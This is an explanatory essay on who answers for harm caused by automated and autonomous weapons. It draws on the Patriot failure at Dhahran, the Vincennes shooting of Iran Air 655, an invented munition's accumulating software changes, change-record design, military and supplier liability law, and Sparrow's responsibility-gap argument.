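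Sometimes engineers know about a fault, but the warning does not reach the people in danger. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had a timekeeping error that grew the longer it ran. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A restart would have cleared the error, so the crew could have protected themselves if someone had told them how many hours the computer could safely run. Commanders should worry when a warning gives no such number, or when a contractor has a list of faults that no unit has seen.

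### Small changes that add up

Small changes are especially hard to add up when different people make them. Suppose the invented munition makes 2 wrongful attacks in every 1,000 searches when it enters service. The reviewers approved it on evidence that the number would stay below 5. Over the next few months, four changes follow:

| Change | Who decides | Effect on the risk | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 searches |
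|---|---|---|---|
| Move the box to open desert with more civilian transmitters | Unit commander | Up by half | 3 |
| Lengthen the search from 20 to 30 minutes | Unit commander | Up by half | 4.5 |
| Install a new recognition model | Programme office | Up by a third | 6 |
| Lower the threshold in the headquarters software | Headquarters staff | Up by half, because the munition more often searches places with no radar to end the search early | 9 |

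If the effects multiply, the risk is now four and a half times its original level, although nobody approved an increase of more than 50%. The third change raised the munition's risk above the figure the reviewers relied on. The programme office may have thought its new model added only a small risk, because it did not know about the busier desert or the longer searches.

The programme office is well placed to check the combined effect of the changes against the original approval, but it would need to know about changes to orders and headquarters settings that it does not control. It should also be able to delay the next change until testers have examined the combined changes.

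Patriot changed in this way over about 20 years. When it entered service in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. The Army used that mode against Scuds in 1991, was pleased with the results and came to rely on it. Hawley writes that the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Crews now needed training to recognise the rare occasions when the computer was wrong, though more automation may have seemed to justify less of it.

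### What a change record needs

Suppose the munition destroys a civilian weather radar at 02:14. Investigators will want to know which changes contributed, who made them and what those people knew. A useful record would contain:

| Entry | What it lets investigators find out |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of the software, model, library, maps and settings at launch | Whether the same mistake happens when they replay the flight |
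| The old and new value of each setting, with times from a shared clock | Which changes came before the mistake |
| The people who requested, made, checked and approved each change | Whether anyone checked their own work |
| The reason for the change, the test results and the known faults | What the approver knew |
| The people who received a warning, and when they confirmed reading it | Where a warning stopped |
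| The expiry time of each temporary setting | Whether an old setting was still active |
| Changes the system made by itself | Whether the operator and the computer were dealing with the same object |

An automatic change to a track number may have contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, when the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* killed all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system had correctly shown it climbing. In one reconstruction, described by Ding, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the crew then asked about the old number, which by then belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Another explanation is that someone misread a falling distance as a falling altitude. A log of automatic renumbering and of each question the crew typed would help investigators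 choose between such explanations, but an on-screen alert at the time would have been better because it could have warned the crew.

The records for one flight may be spread across a company, a programme office, a headquarters and a unit. Each change therefore needs a reference number that all four use. The unit has to store the munition's settings elsewhere before launch, because the munition destroys itself. The people who make changes should be able to add corrections to the records but not erase earlier entries.

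The target-selection records proposed in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would help investigators understand why the munition selected the weather radar, but might not show that an engineer had changed the library the day before. A programme office can easily test its own records by picking an old flight and asking someone who had no part in it to reconstruct every setting.

### Who answers for an engineer's change

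Suppose an engineer changes the munition's software to save power, and the abort command now takes six seconds to work instead of one. A commander sees a civilian lorry and orders an abort, but the munition hits the lorry three seconds later. Who is at fault depends mostly on how far the news of the delay had travelled:

- If the engineer noticed the delay and hid it, the engineer is at fault, and the company may be too.
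- If the company reported it and the programme office released the update without warning units, the fault lies mainly with the programme office.
- If the commander received the warning and launched beside a busy road anyway, the commander bears much of the blame.
- If nobody noticed because the testers never timed an abort, the people who planned and accepted the tests have to explain why.

More than one of these people can be at fault. An engineer who should have fixed the delay is still at fault even if a commander ignored a warning.

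"Command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday military use. In international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of war crimes committed by subordinates under their effective control only if the commanders knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A contractor's engineer is not usually the commander's subordinate, and an honest programming mistake is not usually a war crime, so the doctrine would seldom apply to the delayed abort. The commander remains liable for their own conduct, such as knowingly using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian objects. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which can include negligence.

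In military practice, a captain answers for what happens on the ship, whether or not the captain caused it. This gives captains a strong reason to ask questions, but it can also end an inquiry before investigators examine the system's design, leaving the next crew exposed to the same problem. According to Ding, after the *McCain* collision the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the officials and organisations responsible for the software faced no comparable consequences. The official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times and the company that developed Aegis not once, although it cleared the captain of blame. Ding adds that the military officers who staff such inquiries tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

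American courts give military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them. The supplier must also have warned the government about any dangers it knew of that the government did not. A company that doesn't tell the government about the slower abort could lose this defence. The protection is broader in wartime. A federal appeals court rejected claims by relatives of Flight 655's victims against both the government and companies that had helped build Aegis.

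### The argument that no one is fully responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could commit an atrocity that nobody could fairly be blamed for. The programmer could not foresee everything it would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

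His argument applies best to a weapon whose choices nobody can predict. The invented munition is much more limited, and in the cases above people could usually have found the problem. Engineers knew about the clock error at Dhahran, and sailors knew that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF was unreliable. Many people shared responsibility in those cases, so it is hard to assign, but they were still responsible.

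One reply to Sparrow is to assign duties before the weapon is used. The engineer must report known faults, the tester must state what the tests did not cover, the programme manager must warn every unit, and the commander must keep the weapon within its approved limits. Each person can then be judged on whether they did their duty, even if none of them could have predicted the accident. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in 2015, proposing that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

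Such an agreement would make someone answerable for the harm without enabling that person to prevent it. Hawley calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. An operator who has one second to judge a recognition model's choice is poorly suited to be responsible for catching its mistakes. A fair assignment of duties gives each person the information, time and authority to carry them out, including the power to refuse a change.

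A weapon may kill civilians through a fault that careful people had no reasonable way to find. Punishing one of those people would not make the next weapon safer, but the state can still pay compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.
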